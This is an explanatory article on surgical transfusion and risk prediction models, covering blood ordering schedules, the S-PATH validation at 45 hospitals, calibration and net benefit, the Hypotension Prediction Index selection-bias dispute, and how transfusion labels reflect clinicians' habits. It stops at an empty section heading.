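# Surgical risk and transfusion prediction models: validation, failures in use, overuse of blood and monitoring

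## Preparing blood for an operation and predicting who will need it

A surgical risk prediction model is a formula or trained program that uses facts about a patient and a planned operation to estimate the probability of an outcome such as death, a complication, a stay in intensive care or a blood transfusion. Hospitals run these models before surgery, while clinicians can still order tests, book a bed, prepare blood or change the plan.

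About 20 million people have surgery in the United States each year, and about 1 million of them need blood, according to *AI-driven Clinical Decision Support for Perioperative Blood Orders*, Washington University's registry record for a trial of one transfusion model. *Multicenter Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Surgical Transfusion Risk* (Lou, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that surgery accounts for roughly a fifth of the red cells that US hospitals transfuse. But at the median hospital of the 45 in that study, only 1.5% of surgical patients received red cells in the operating room. Hospitals have to decide in advance which patients to prepare blood for, because preparing it takes longer than a bleeding patient can wait.

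### From booking to transfusion

After a surgeon books an operation, a clinician, often in a preoperative clinic, decides whether to order a type and screen. This blood test finds the patient's blood group and any antibodies that would make donor blood unsafe. In its *Surgical Blood Ordering Schedule Adults* (2023), NHS Lothian asks staff to write the procedure and the date of surgery on the request so that the laboratory can plan its stock and process urgent samples first. Whoever draws the blood confirms the patient's identity and labels the tube at the bedside.

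The laboratory first types the sample for the ABO and RhD groups, which takes about 15 minutes by hand (Duncan, *Pre-transfusion testing*, in the Canadian Blood Services guide). It then screens for other antibodies by testing the patient's plasma against type O red cells that carry the most important antigens (markers on the cell surface). People acquire these antibodies through an earlier transfusion or pregnancy. Barnhard (2018), a transfusion physician at the University of California, Davis, estimates that 1–3% of the general patient population has them, while *A Novel Approach to Preoperative Blood Orders*, an editorial by Turan, Waters and Sessler (2013), gives 5–10%.

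If the antibody screen is positive, the laboratory must identify the antibody and then find donor units that lack the matching antigen. NZ Blood Service's *Testing in Blood Bank* allows about 40 minutes for the identification alone. Difficult cases go to a reference laboratory and can take days, so Barnhard recommends drawing the sample early, within the 30 days before an elective procedure. But if the patient has received red cells or been pregnant in the past three months, Canadian practice limits the sample's validity to 96 hours because new antibodies may still be forming.

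The next step is the crossmatch, which matches particular donor units to the patient. In a serological crossmatch, a technician mixes donor cells with the patient's plasma and looks for a reaction. In an electronic crossmatch, a computer checks the records instead. Laboratories allow the electronic method only for patients with a negative screen and no history of a significant antibody. For those patients, a type and screen is usually enough preparation, because the blood bank can match and label a unit within minutes of a call from the operating room. When a crossmatch is ordered in advance, the laboratory typically holds the compatible units for that patient for a set time, as OpenAnesthesia's *ABCs of Blood Transfusions* explains.

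Someone then has to carry the blood to the operating room. Lou (2023) allows 15 to 30 minutes for this in *External validation of a publicly available machine learning model*, a slide talk by the anaesthesiologist who led the 45-hospital study. The times below also include those that the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS) publishes for its staff in *Blood Product Availability*. The UAMS times are longer than the textbook figures.

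| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Blood group only | about 15 minutes | Duncan; UAMS |
| Antibody screen only | 30–60 minutes | Duncan |
| Full type and screen | 92 minutes | UAMS |
| Type, screen and crossmatch, no antibodies | 122 minutes | UAMS |
| Type, screen and crossmatch, antibodies present | 4 hours or more | UAMS |
| Electronic crossmatch after a negative screen | minutes | Duncan |
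| Delivery to the operating room | 15–30 minutes | Lou |

The anaesthetist either transfuses the unit or returns it. The blood bank can restock a returned unit if it has stayed cold enough; otherwise it discards the unit. Units that never leave the blood bank can also go to waste. *Reviewing the blood ordering schedule for elective orthopedic surgeries* describes blood banks issuing newer bags while older ones, reserved for elective patients, continue to age.

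A patient who bleeds without any of this preparation can still get blood. According to Trudeau, Dawe and Shih in *Massive hemorrhage and emergency transfusion*, type O red cells are available immediately, units of the patient's own group usually within 15 minutes, and fully tested blood often after another 30 to 60 minutes. Type O red cells carry no A or B antigens, so they suit most people, but they may not be safe for a patient who has one of the rarer antibodies.

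Trauma care provides the clearest evidence of how much a few minutes' delay in getting blood matters. In *Every Minute Counts*, Meyer, Vincent and colleagues (2017) followed 680 badly injured patients at 12 North American trauma centres and recorded the time from the call for blood to the arrival of the first cooler. The median was 8 minutes. After adjustment for injury severity, vital signs on arrival and early treatment, each extra minute was associated with 5% higher odds of death within 24 hours. About 14.7% of the patients died in that period, and if the relation is causal, a further five minutes would raise that risk to about 18%. The delays were not assigned at random, and a trauma patient in shock is far sicker than most surgical patients, so the figure does not carry over directly to a planned hip replacement. However, a patient whose artery is torn during a planned operation can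 be in nearly as much danger as a trauma patient. In *Delayed Transfusions* (2026), SHOT, the national scheme to which British hospitals report transfusion errors, counted 308 reports of delayed transfusion in 2025, with 15 associated deaths, across all UK hospital care, not only surgery.

### The blood ordering schedule

Most hospitals decide which patients to prepare blood for by using a maximum surgical blood ordering schedule (MSBOS), a list of recommended blood orders for each type of operation. Friedman and colleagues drew up the first one in 1976. For decades, hospitals mostly wrote their schedules by consensus, with the head of the blood bank asking a group of surgeons how much blood they expected each operation to use.

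A data-driven schedule starts with each procedure's transfusion rate, the percentage of past patients who received red cells during surgery. Current guidelines support using these rates to decide what to order, for instance by recommending a type and screen for every procedure with a rate above 5%. Frank and colleagues, whose method Turan and colleagues reviewed in an editorial, sorted 1,632 procedures into 135 similar groups and assigned each group one of five recommendations. They based these on the transfusion rate, the median blood loss, the average number of units per patient, and whether the operation was a transplant or major vascular surgery. They also considered the surgeons' own view of the risk of major bleeding, so the method still relied partly on consensus.

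Hospitals must also decide how many units to reserve for procedures that call for them. One common rule is to reserve enough for 85–90% of patients, and ARUP Laboratories describe a schedule that sets every order at the 90th percentile of past use. Suppose that of 100 patients having some operation, 80 use no blood, 8 use one unit, 6 use two and 6 use four. The 90th percentile is two units, so the hospital would reserve 200 units for patients who use 44 in total. That is about 4.5 units reserved for each one used, well above the customary benchmark of no more than two units crossmatched for each one transfused.

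Dexter, Wu and Epstein (2026), in *Development of an optimal maximum surgical blood ordering schedule*, describe an algorithm that takes the permitted ratio as given, 2 to 1 for example, and assigns reserved units to minimize the chance that a patient needs more than the schedule has set aside. In testing it on 192,822 cases, they also found that the number of units patients receive does not follow a Poisson distribution, which would have let a hospital calculate that number from the chance of any transfusion. Knowing that a patient has a 10% chance of needing blood is therefore not enough to decide how many units to reserve.

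However a hospital builds its schedule, everyone having the same operation gets the same recommendation, even though their needs vary. Ural, Volpi-Abadie and colleagues note that most schedules recommend at least two crossmatched units for heart surgery, although studies have found that more than half of heart surgery patients receive no blood.

Some of the difference between patients is simple arithmetic. A rule of thumb in anaesthesia estimates how much blood a patient can lose before needing a transfusion:

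allowable loss = blood volume × (starting haematocrit − lowest acceptable haematocrit) ÷ starting haematocrit

A blood order schedule has one entry for each operation, but patients having the same operation differ in how much blood they can lose before they need a transfusion. The haematocrit is the share of blood volume made up of red cells. If the lowest acceptable haematocrit is 21%, a 90 kg man with about 6.3 litres of blood and a haematocrit of 45% can lose about 3.4 litres. A 50 kg woman with anaemia, who has about 3.25 litres and a haematocrit of 30%, can lose about 1 litre. If each loses 1.5 litres during the operation, she needs blood and he does not. A patient whose blood clots poorly will also lose more from the same incision. Clinicians are supposed to adjust for these differences themselves. Transfusion Ontario's *Maximum Surgical Blood Order Schedule (MSBOS) Development Tool*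 calls the schedule a guide that should not interfere with judgement about the individual patient.

### What a transfusion model adds

A transfusion prediction model is meant to make that adjustment systematically. The best-studied example is S-PATH (Surgical Personalized Anticipation of Transfusion Hazard), which a group at Washington University in St Louis developed and made public. In *Personalized Surgical Transfusion Risk Prediction Using Machine Learning*, Lou, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained four kinds of model on 3,049,617 operations at 722 hospitals from a national registry of surgical quality. The outcome label, the recorded event that the models learned to predict, was a red cell transfusion. A gradient boosting model predicted it best.

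Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and converts the sum into a probability. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient (is the haematocrit below 30%?) that ends in a number. The training program builds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

S-PATH takes 20 inputs:

- age, sex, height and weight;
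- whether the patient has high blood pressure, heart failure, chronic lung disease or diabetes, is on dialysis, or smokes;
- eight blood results: haematocrit, platelet count, two clotting times (INR and PTT), creatinine, sodium, albumin and bilirubin;
- whether the operation is elective;
- the hospital's own past transfusion rate for the procedure.

That last input is also the number a hospital uses to build an MSBOS. Lou gives the example of an operation on the oesophagus at a hospital where 6 of 60 earlier patients had received red cells. The model uses 10% as the procedure's risk, then adjusts the estimate using the other 19 facts. A hospital that transfuses more readily, or whose surgeons take on harder cases, supplies higher rates, which raise the predictions without anyone retraining the model. The rate needs at least 50 past cases to be reliable. In the 45-hospital study, Lou and colleagues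 left out the 2.1% of operations with fewer past cases than this, so they did not test the model on each hospital's rarest procedures.

The procedure rate and the haematocrit contribute most to the predictions, which fits the arithmetic above. Similarly, *Development and Validation of a Risk Model to Predict Intraoperative Blood Transfusion*, which presents a score that clinicians can add up by hand, reports preoperative anaemia as the strongest predictor. S-PATH does not account for the patient's medicines, genetic disorders, the surgeon's skill or how close the operation comes to a large blood vessel. A clinician may therefore know of a risk that is not included in the model, such as a tumour wrapped around the vena cava. Even so, at most of the 45 hospitals S-PATH could identify the same share of transfused patients as an MSBOS while using fewer type and screens.

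### Calculators for death and complications

Other surgical risk models predict death or complications rather than transfusion. The American College of Surgeons' online calculator, built on the same registry as S-PATH, uses the procedure and about 20 facts about the patient to estimate the chances of death, pneumonia, kidney failure and other complications. The British Surgical Outcome Risk Tool estimates the risk of death within 30 days from six facts, including the urgency of the operation and whether the patient has cancer. The Revised Cardiac Risk Index, an older tool, covers only heart complications and gives one point for each of six risk factors. Some newer machine-learning models predict admission to intensive care.

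These estimates inform larger decisions than how much blood to order. A high predicted risk of death can lead a team to book an intensive care bed, and under British standards for emergency abdominal surgery, patients should receive critical care once that risk reaches 5%. A high cardiac risk may prompt an echocardiogram or an exercise test. The team may postpone the operation to treat anaemia or heart failure, choose a smaller operation, or advise against surgery. An overestimate can therefore deprive a patient of an operation that would have helped, whereas an overestimate from a transfusion model usually leads to a needless blood test or a reserved unit.

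### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A model predicts the probability that a patient will need blood, but someone has to choose the threshold above which it recommends an action such as a type and screen. Any threshold produces both false alarms, where the model flags a patient who turns out not to need blood, and missed cases, where it does not flag a patient who needs blood. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms.

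Lou and colleagues set the threshold to reach a sensitivity of 96%, which means that the model flags 96% of the patients who go on to need blood. At a hospital with 10,000 operations a year, where 150 patients need red cells during surgery, it would flag 144 of those patients and miss 6. If it flagged 3,250 patients in all, about the share that S-PATH flagged at the median hospital, 3,106 would be false alarms, more than 21 for every patient correctly flagged.

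That is a better trade than it looks, because a missed case is worse than an unneeded test. Medicare, the US public insurer, pays $15.75 for a type and screen, though the full cost to the hospital may be several times that. When a case is missed, the laboratory has to start from nothing while the patient bleeds. Most of the six would probably survive on emergency type O blood. The danger is to those who bleed fastest and to the few with antibodies, for whom finding safe blood may take hours.

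If a missed case does *k* times the harm of a false alarm, ordering the test is worthwhile whenever the patient's risk is above 1 ÷ (*k* + 1). At a 5% threshold, one missed case therefore counts as much as 19 false alarms. At Medicare's price, 19 tests cost about $300, and even several times that seems a small price for avoiding a haemorrhage without matched blood. Instead of calculating a ratio, Lou and colleagues took the 96% target from expert opinion, which they describe as largely in line with what surveyed clinicians want.

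An unnecessary crossmatch also does more harm than an unnecessary type and screen, because it can reserve units that another patient may need that afternoon. The type and screen uses only a tube of blood and some laboratory time. A hospital that uses one model for both decisions therefore needs a higher risk threshold for ordering a crossmatch.

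## How surgical risk models are tested before use

A threshold of 5% only makes sense if about 5 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 5% need blood. Researchers check this, and how well the model ranks patients by risk, by running it on operations whose outcomes they already know. How useful the results are to a hospital depends on which measure the researchers report and where the test patients came from.

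### Measures of performance

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of unaffected patients that the model wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area also has a simpler meaning. Pair every patient who had the outcome with every patient who did not, and count how often the model gave the first one the higher risk:

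AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

If a hospital operates on 10,000 patients and transfuses 150 of them, there are 150 × 9,850, or about 1.48 million, ways to pair a transfused patient with one who wasn't transfused. A model with an AUROC of 0.93 gives the transfused patient the higher predicted risk in about 1.37 million of those pairs.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model that predicts half of every patient's true risk has the same AUROC as one that gets every risk right. AUROC also depends on the mix of operations. Adding thousands of cataract operations, in which almost nobody needs blood, creates many easy comparisons between patients who needed blood and patients who didn't. This raises the AUROC without making the model any better at predicting which hip replacement patients will need blood.

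Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. Statisticians summarise it by fitting a line to the test patients:

log odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log odds of the predicted risk

For a perfectly calibrated model, the calibration intercept, *a*, is 0 and the calibration slope, *b*, is 1. If *b* is 1 and *a* is −0.69, the true odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability) are half the predicted odds, so patients with a predicted risk of 10% have a true risk of about 5%. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. For example, if *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.7, patients with a predicted risk of 2% have a true risk of about 6%, and those with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of 82%. Many papers report the intercept with *b* held at 1 because it shows directly whether predicted risks are too high or too low on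 average.

Extreme predictions often come from training on too few patients. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known true risks and fitted a form of logistic regression that works well for rare outcomes. With 200 patients and a 3% event rate (about six events), the median calibration slope in one scenario was 0.53.

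A calibration curve plots the observed rate of the outcome against the predicted risk, either for groups of patients with similar predictions or as a smoothed line. It can show errors that the intercept and slope miss, such as predictions that are right at both ends and too high in the middle. For blood orders, the important part of the curve is below about 10%, which a plot running from 0 to 100% squeezes into the bottom left corner. Some papers give a significance test instead, most often the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which compares observed and expected events in ten risk groups. An average error of one percentage point is large for a transfusion model whose average prediction is 1.5%, but the test detected an error of that size only 35% of the time in Ebrahim's simulations.

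The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration in one number, the average squared gap between the predicted risk *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect, but almost any model gets a low score when the outcome is rare. Suppose 2% of patients need blood and a model predicts a 2% risk for everyone. Its score is 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196, although it cannot distinguish patients who will need blood from those who won't. A published score of 0.018 for the same outcome is only 8% better, even though it is close to 0.

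Net benefit brings in the harm of each kind of error. For *N* patients and a threshold *t*, with TP for the flagged patients who have the outcome and FP for the flagged patients who do not:

net benefit = (TP − FP × *t*/(1 − *t*)) ÷ *N*

The fraction *t*/(1 − *t*) is the weight given to one false alarm, and equals 1 ÷ *k* in the previous section's notation. At the hospital described there, S-PATH flags 144 of the 150 patients who need red cells and 3,106 who do not. If a missed case is as bad as 99 unneeded tests, which corresponds to a threshold of 1%, the net benefit is (144 − 3,106/99) ÷ 10,000, or 0.0113. This is equivalent to finding 113 patients with no false alarms. Testing everyone has a net benefit of 0.0051. If a missed case is only as bad as 19 unneeded tests, the net benefit of using S-PATH falls to −0.0019, which is worse than testing nobody. Aiming for 96% sensitivity at this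 hospital is therefore reasonable only if one considers a missed case at least 22 times as bad as an unneeded type and screen.

### From random splits to randomised trials

The weakest common design is a random split. Researchers set aside perhaps a fifth of their patients at random, train the model on the rest and test it on those set aside. This detects overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training data, but little else, because both groups had the same surgeons, laboratory and record-keeping habits.

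Testing a model on later patients is harder because conditions may have changed since the training data were collected, for example when a model trained on operations up to 2022 is tested on those from 2024. External validation uses patients from hospitals that did not supply the training data, where the case mix and how readily doctors transfuse can also differ.

All of these designs use completed records, often cleaned beforehand. In a silent run, the hospital connects the model to its live record system and stores a prediction for each upcoming operation without showing it to anyone. This reveals problems that are not visible in research data, such as blood test results that arrive after the order is due, or diagnosis codes that staff enter only at discharge.

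In a randomised trial, researchers show predictions to some clinicians, or for some patients, and not others. Of these designs, only a randomised trial can show whether a model changes what clinicians order or how patients fare. The group that developed S-PATH has registered one, described in a later section. A small trial can still be less informative for a hospital than a large external validation, particularly about rare harms such as a haemorrhage without matched blood.

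### S-PATH at 45 hospitals

The 2025 study by Lou and colleagues combined two of these designs, since its patients came from other hospitals and later years. The researchers registered their protocol in advance and took data from a consortium that pools anaesthesia records. They used operations from 2016 to 2019 only to calculate each hospital's transfusion rate for each procedure. They then ran the published S-PATH code, without retraining, on 3,275,956 operations from 2020 and 2021, and compared it with an MSBOS approach that used the procedure's past transfusion rate as every patient's risk. For both methods, they set a separate threshold at each hospital to meet the 96% sensitivity target and counted how many patients would have had a type and screen.

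| Median across 45 hospitals | S-PATH | MSBOS approach |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.929 | 0.857 |
| Sensitivity | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Patients advised to have a type and screen | 32.5% | 51.6% |
| Tests for each transfused patient found (rough) | 23 | 36 |

The last row is the share of patients tested divided by the share both flagged and transfused, using the median transfusion rate of 1.5%. It is approximate because the medians come from different hospitals. If S-PATH flagged the same share of patients at a hospital that transfuses only 0.6% of its patients (the lower quartile), it would take more than 50 tests to find each transfused patient.

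The median reduction in testing was 17.9 percentage points. Across all the hospitals, this meant 631,655 fewer tests, worth about $10 million at Medicare's price. S-PATH's AUROC was above 0.91 at more than three-quarters of the hospitals. It tended to be lower and more variable at hospitals with fewer operations, so Lou and colleagues recommend testing the model locally before use, especially at small hospitals.

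The ranking result is strong, but the 96% sensitivity is less certain because the researchers evidently chose each threshold on the same operations they used to measure sensitivity. They used the earlier years only for procedure rates, and the sensitivities are too uniform for any other explanation. The median hospital had roughly 950 transfused patients over the two years. If the thresholds had been fixed beforehand, chance alone would have spread the sensitivities of the middle half of hospitals over almost a percentage point, but they lay between 95.8% and 96.0%. The comparison between the two methods is still fair because both had the same advantage. However, a hospital has to choose its threshold from past patients and apply it to future ones. If sensitivity then fell to 92%, a hospital with 150 transfused patients a year would miss 12 of them instead of 6.

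The MSBOS comparator also differs from the schedules that guidelines describe. At the median hospital, only 28% of operations were procedures with a transfusion rate above 1%, yet the MSBOS approach flagged about half of all patients. To reach 96% sensitivity, it must have recommended tests for many procedures with rates below 1%, whereas a schedule based on the guideline's example would start at 5%. That schedule would lead to far fewer tests but miss more patients who need a transfusion. S-PATH's advantage is therefore clearest for hospitals that aim to miss almost none of these patients.

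The consortium's data did not reliably record type and screens, so the number the 45 hospitals actually ordered is unknown. Lou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which more than half of surgical patients had one, and argue that S-PATH would reduce testing by more than they estimated. They may be right, but their argument does not show how many of the transfused patients clinicians would have ordered the test for, or whether S-PATH would miss more or fewer of these patients than clinicians do.

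The article has one sentence on calibration, which refers readers to plots in the online supplement. This gap matters more than it seems because the researchers chose the threshold separately for each hospital. If S-PATH's predicted risks were twice as high as they should be at one hospital, the researchers' method would have picked a threshold twice as high there, and the sensitivity and number of tests would have been the same. A hospital that used the model with a fixed threshold of 1% or 5% would not get this correction.

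An earlier test by the same group, *National Multi-Institutional Validation of a Surgical Transfusion Risk Prediction Model* (2024), covered 1,000,927 operations at 414 hospitals. The overall AUROC was 0.910 without local tuning and 0.925 with it. The middle half of hospitals had AUROCs from 0.849 to 0.944, and no hospital characteristic in the study explained the variation. Some of it is probably chance, since the average hospital contributed only about 2,400 operations and few of those patients would have received blood. The data came from the same registry as S-PATH's training data, so many of these hospitals had probably contributed to it. That makes the test weaker than the 2025 one, even though it included more hospitals.

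### The quality of the wider literature

Few surgical models have been tested as thoroughly as S-PATH. *Prediction of Complications and Prognostication in Perioperative Medicine* (Arina, Kaczorek and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 103 studies of machine-learning tools for surgical patients. Three-quarters of the models had only a retrospective internal test. Only one study resembled a randomised trial, and it was unblinded and had 68 patients.

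*Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 23 studies of models that predict bleeding during an operation. Seventeen came from single hospitals. The studies' definitions of major bleeding ranged from 200 ml to more than 5,000 ml, so comparing their models' scores is nearly meaningless. When researchers tested a model elsewhere, its performance often fell, in one case from an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.63. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) covered the most studies, 190, of which 62% used data from one centre.

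| Review | Studies | Search ended | High or unclear risk of bias | Externally validated | Reported calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arina and colleagues | 103 | August 2023 | 90% | 13% | no figure |
| Dong and colleagues | 190 | June 2023 | no figure | no figure | 20.5% |
| Yan and colleagues | 23 | April 2025 | 100% (all high) | 26% | 43% |

The ratings of bias come from PROBAST, a checklist that covers participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. A high risk of bias in any of these areas makes the whole study high risk, so a poor rating does not prove that a model's predictions are wrong. But Arina and colleagues give serious reasons for the poor ratings, including too few events for the number of predictors and no clear account of how the researchers dealt with overfitting.

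The low figures for calibration matter most for blood ordering. All the models in the review by Arina and colleagues had a reported AUROC, which can show that a model ranks the right patients highest. But a hospital needs calibration to judge whether a patient with a predicted risk of 6% belongs above a 5% threshold.

### The Hypotension Prediction Index

Even an external validation can mislead if researchers select the test cases badly. The most thoroughly argued example in surgery is the Hypotension Prediction Index, which Edwards Lifesciences includes in its patient monitors. The index, a score from 0 to 100, uses the shape of the arterial pressure wave to predict hypotension, defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Its developers reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predictions five minutes ahead.

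Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, noticed that at one threshold on the published curve, the index caught more than 60% of hypotensive events with practically no false alarms, which is hard to believe of any forecast made during surgery. They traced this to how the developers had picked their samples. Positive samples came from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before a spell of hypotension, whatever the pressure was at that moment, while negative samples came from the middle of 30-minute stretches in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg.

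As a result, hypotension followed every sample with a pressure below 75 mmHg. A patient who stayed at 72 mmHg for half an hour without becoming hypotensive could not appear in the data. A rule based only on the current pressure could flag everyone below 75 mmHg without raising a false alarm. Enevoldsen and Vistisen compare this to removing everyone under 60 from the healthy group and then "predicting" disease in all younger people. They reproduced the odd curve with simulated data. The developers had selected the training data the same way, so the index had probably learned to rely heavily on the current pressure.

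Six of eight later validation studies showed the same skewed curve. A study by Ranucci and colleagues avoided the problem and found an AUROC of 0.768, though this was based on only 77 hypotensive events. In an accompanying editorial, Wijeysundera (2022) called for new validation studies free of selection bias.

Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) replied in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. Five of the fourteen authors worked for Edwards, and most of the others had received money from the company. The team reanalysed data from 2,022 patients using both the original method and one that went forward in time. The forward method took every usable 20-second reading outside a hypotensive spell and checked whether hypotension followed within the next 5, 10 or 15 minutes.

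| AUROC | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, original method | 0.957 | 0.933 | 0.929 |
| Index, forward method | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.926 |
| Current pressure alone, forward method | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.932 |

Davies and colleagues concluded that the index predicts hypotension well and that the choice of method makes little difference. Their first two rows support that, although the forward method makes the task easier by counting hypotension that is about to start as well as hypotension five minutes away. But the third row supports the critics' main point, since the current pressure alone, which the monitor already displays, predicted hypotension as well as the index did.

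Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues also found later that the index and a simple pressure threshold predicted hypotension equally well during non-cardiac surgery (*The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*). The review *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites a study of 100 patients in which the rank correlation between the index and the current pressure was 0.99. Edwards' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software* page nevertheless advertises the index as a better predictor than mean arterial pressure, based on a retrospective analysis at two centres.

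Trials have found that patients spend less time with low blood pressure when clinicians use the Hypotension Prediction Index. In *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension*, a 2026 trial with 96 women having planned caesareans, the median time-weighted shortfall below 65 mmHg was 0.24 mmHg with the index and 1.67 mmHg without it. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial in 150 lung surgery patients in which the index group also had less hypotension. That trial found no reduction in kidney injury, but with only eight cases in total it was unlikely to detect one. Its index group also received a fixed treatment plan when the index was high, which the other patients did not. Neither trial compared the index with an alarm set at a higher pressure, such as 75 mmHg, so the benefit may come from acting earlier rather than from the algorithm.

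### Complex and simple models

Testing can show whether a complicated risk model predicts better than a simple one given the same facts. The usual simple model is logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Logistic Regression for Postoperative Mortality Prediction* (Escandón-Villalobos, Elguezabal-Rodelo and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies that had tried both on the same abdominal surgery patients. The machine-learning models had an AUROC about 0.058 higher for death within 30 days and 0.051 higher for death within 90 days. But the 30-day results varied widely between studies, and none of the 11 studies had a low risk of bias. Overfitting and a lack of external validation were among the main reasons, and both tend to favour the more flexible model.

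The gap between simple and complex models is smaller in larger or more careful comparisons. *Simple models match complex AI in surgery risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes a preprint in which researchers trained several models on almost 5 million operations from 2018 to 2022 and tested them on 963,565 from 2024. The best model was a transformer, the kind of neural network used in large language models. Its AUROC was 0.010 to 0.030 higher than that of logistic regression, depending on the outcome.

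Complex models may predict no better than logistic regression when there is little data. *Predicting the Unpredictable* presents a calculator for gynaecological cancer surgery, built from data on about 1,800 patients, of whom 24 died. For death, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.702, random forest (an average of many decision trees) had 0.712, and gradient boosting had 0.663. With so few deaths, chance could explain all of these differences. For complications, of which there were 501, logistic regression and random forest also had similar AUROCs, 0.689 and 0.694.

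Transfusion may be an exception. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Patient Blood Management* reports that boosted trees consistently beat logistic regression at predicting transfusion in surgical patients. A plausible reason is that the effect of one predictor can depend on another. For example, a low haematocrit greatly raises the chance of transfusion in a liver resection but hardly changes it in a cataract operation. Logistic regression misses this interaction unless someone adds a term for it.

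The largest recent gap between machine learning and logistic regression calls for more caution. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified comparison of machine learning paradigms for blood transfusion prediction*, studied 3,342 children having heart surgery at one hospital. A neural network reached an AUROC of 0.904 for red cell transfusion, against 0.805 for logistic regression. But they picked the neural network as the best of 15 algorithms on the same random fifth of patients used to test it, which exaggerates its lead. Two clotting times were also missing for 75% of the children. One method of filling in the missing values gave a preliminary model an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.757 to 0.781 for five other methods. The filled-in values may have carried information about the outcome, which a test at another hospital could check.

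Even small improvements in AUROC can be useful. At the 45 hospitals, S-PATH's AUROC was 0.07 higher than that of the MSBOS approach, with 18 fewer tests per 100 patients. If the reduction in tests were proportional to the difference in AUROC, which it may not be, an improvement of 0.02 would avoid about 5 tests per 100 patients. A hospital has to weigh that benefit against the cost of maintaining the model and the difficulty of diagnosing its failures.

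More advanced models do not remove the problem of calibration either. Ebrahim compared logistic regression with three tabular foundation models. These are large neural networks that their developers train in advance on simulated tables, and they then predict from a hospital's data without further fitting. Across 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, the foundation models were meaningfully more accurate than logistic regression in 25–38% and meaningfully less accurate in none. However, their calibration slopes were mostly no better than those of logistic regression.

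Training sample size was a problem for every method. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 3%, logistic regression and the two better foundation models had an acceptable average risk, intercept and slope in only 35–50% of samples, and the third foundation model did in 1–3%. A hospital that transfuses 1.5% of its surgical patients would have 45 transfusions in a sample of that size, half as many as in the simulation. When the event rate differed between the training and test populations, none of the models stayed calibrated on real data, though recalibration on 500 local patients largely corrected this.

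## Learning from past treatment instead of patient need

A calibrated model's predictions match the recorded outcomes. A recorded transfusion is a clinician's decision, unlike death or pneumonia, which happen to the patient. Given the same patient and the same blood loss, one anaesthetist might give a unit while another waits. A model trained on these records uses whichever decision was made as its outcome label.

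For a patient with characteristics *x*, the chance of a transfusion has two parts:

P(transfused | *x*) = Σ P(haemoglobin falls to *h* | *x*) × P(transfused | *h*, *x*)

The sum runs over every level *h* to which haemoglobin might fall. Haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, is normally at least 12 grams per decilitre (g/dL). Its value in g/dL is roughly a third of the haematocrit percentage. How far haemoglobin falls depends mostly on the patient and the surgery, while the chance of a transfusion at a given level depends largely on the clinicians. A model trained only on who received blood estimates the sum, so it cannot separate the effect of heavy bleeding from that of clinicians transfusing early.

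### From local habit to prediction

Suppose two hospitals each perform 1,000 hip replacements on similar patients who bleed equally. Hospital A gives blood only when haemoglobin falls below 7.5 g/dL. Hospital B also gives it to half of the patients whose haemoglobin falls to between 7.5 and 10.

| Lowest haemoglobin (g/dL) | Patients at each hospital | Transfused at A | Transfused at B |
|---|---|---|---|
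| Below 7.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 7.5 to 10 | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Above 10 | 650 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 200 |

A model trained at hospital B predicts an average risk of 20%. About 200 in 1,000 of the next year's patients will again receive blood, so the model will look perfectly calibrated if B tests it on them. The prediction is correct for stocking the blood bank, which must supply whatever clinicians order, but wrong as advice about who needs blood. An anaesthetist at B who compares her own transfusion rate of 20% with the model's average will conclude that her practice is normal.

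At hospital A, the same model would predict four times as many transfusions as patients receive. Recalibration would fix this only by fitting the predictions to hospital A's transfusion habits instead of hospital B's. No one can tell from the transfusion records which hospital treats its patients better.

S-PATH uses each hospital's past transfusion rates as an input, so its predictions reflect local habits. Lou and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain its consistent performance at 45 hospitals. They also acknowledge that S-PATH may have learned clinicians' unconscious biases about whom to transfuse, though its performance did not differ meaningfully by race. That result does not rule out bias, because performance was measured against recorded transfusions. If clinicians gave blood to one group at higher haemoglobin levels than another, a model that accurately reproduced this habit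 would perform equally well for both groups.

### How far practice varies

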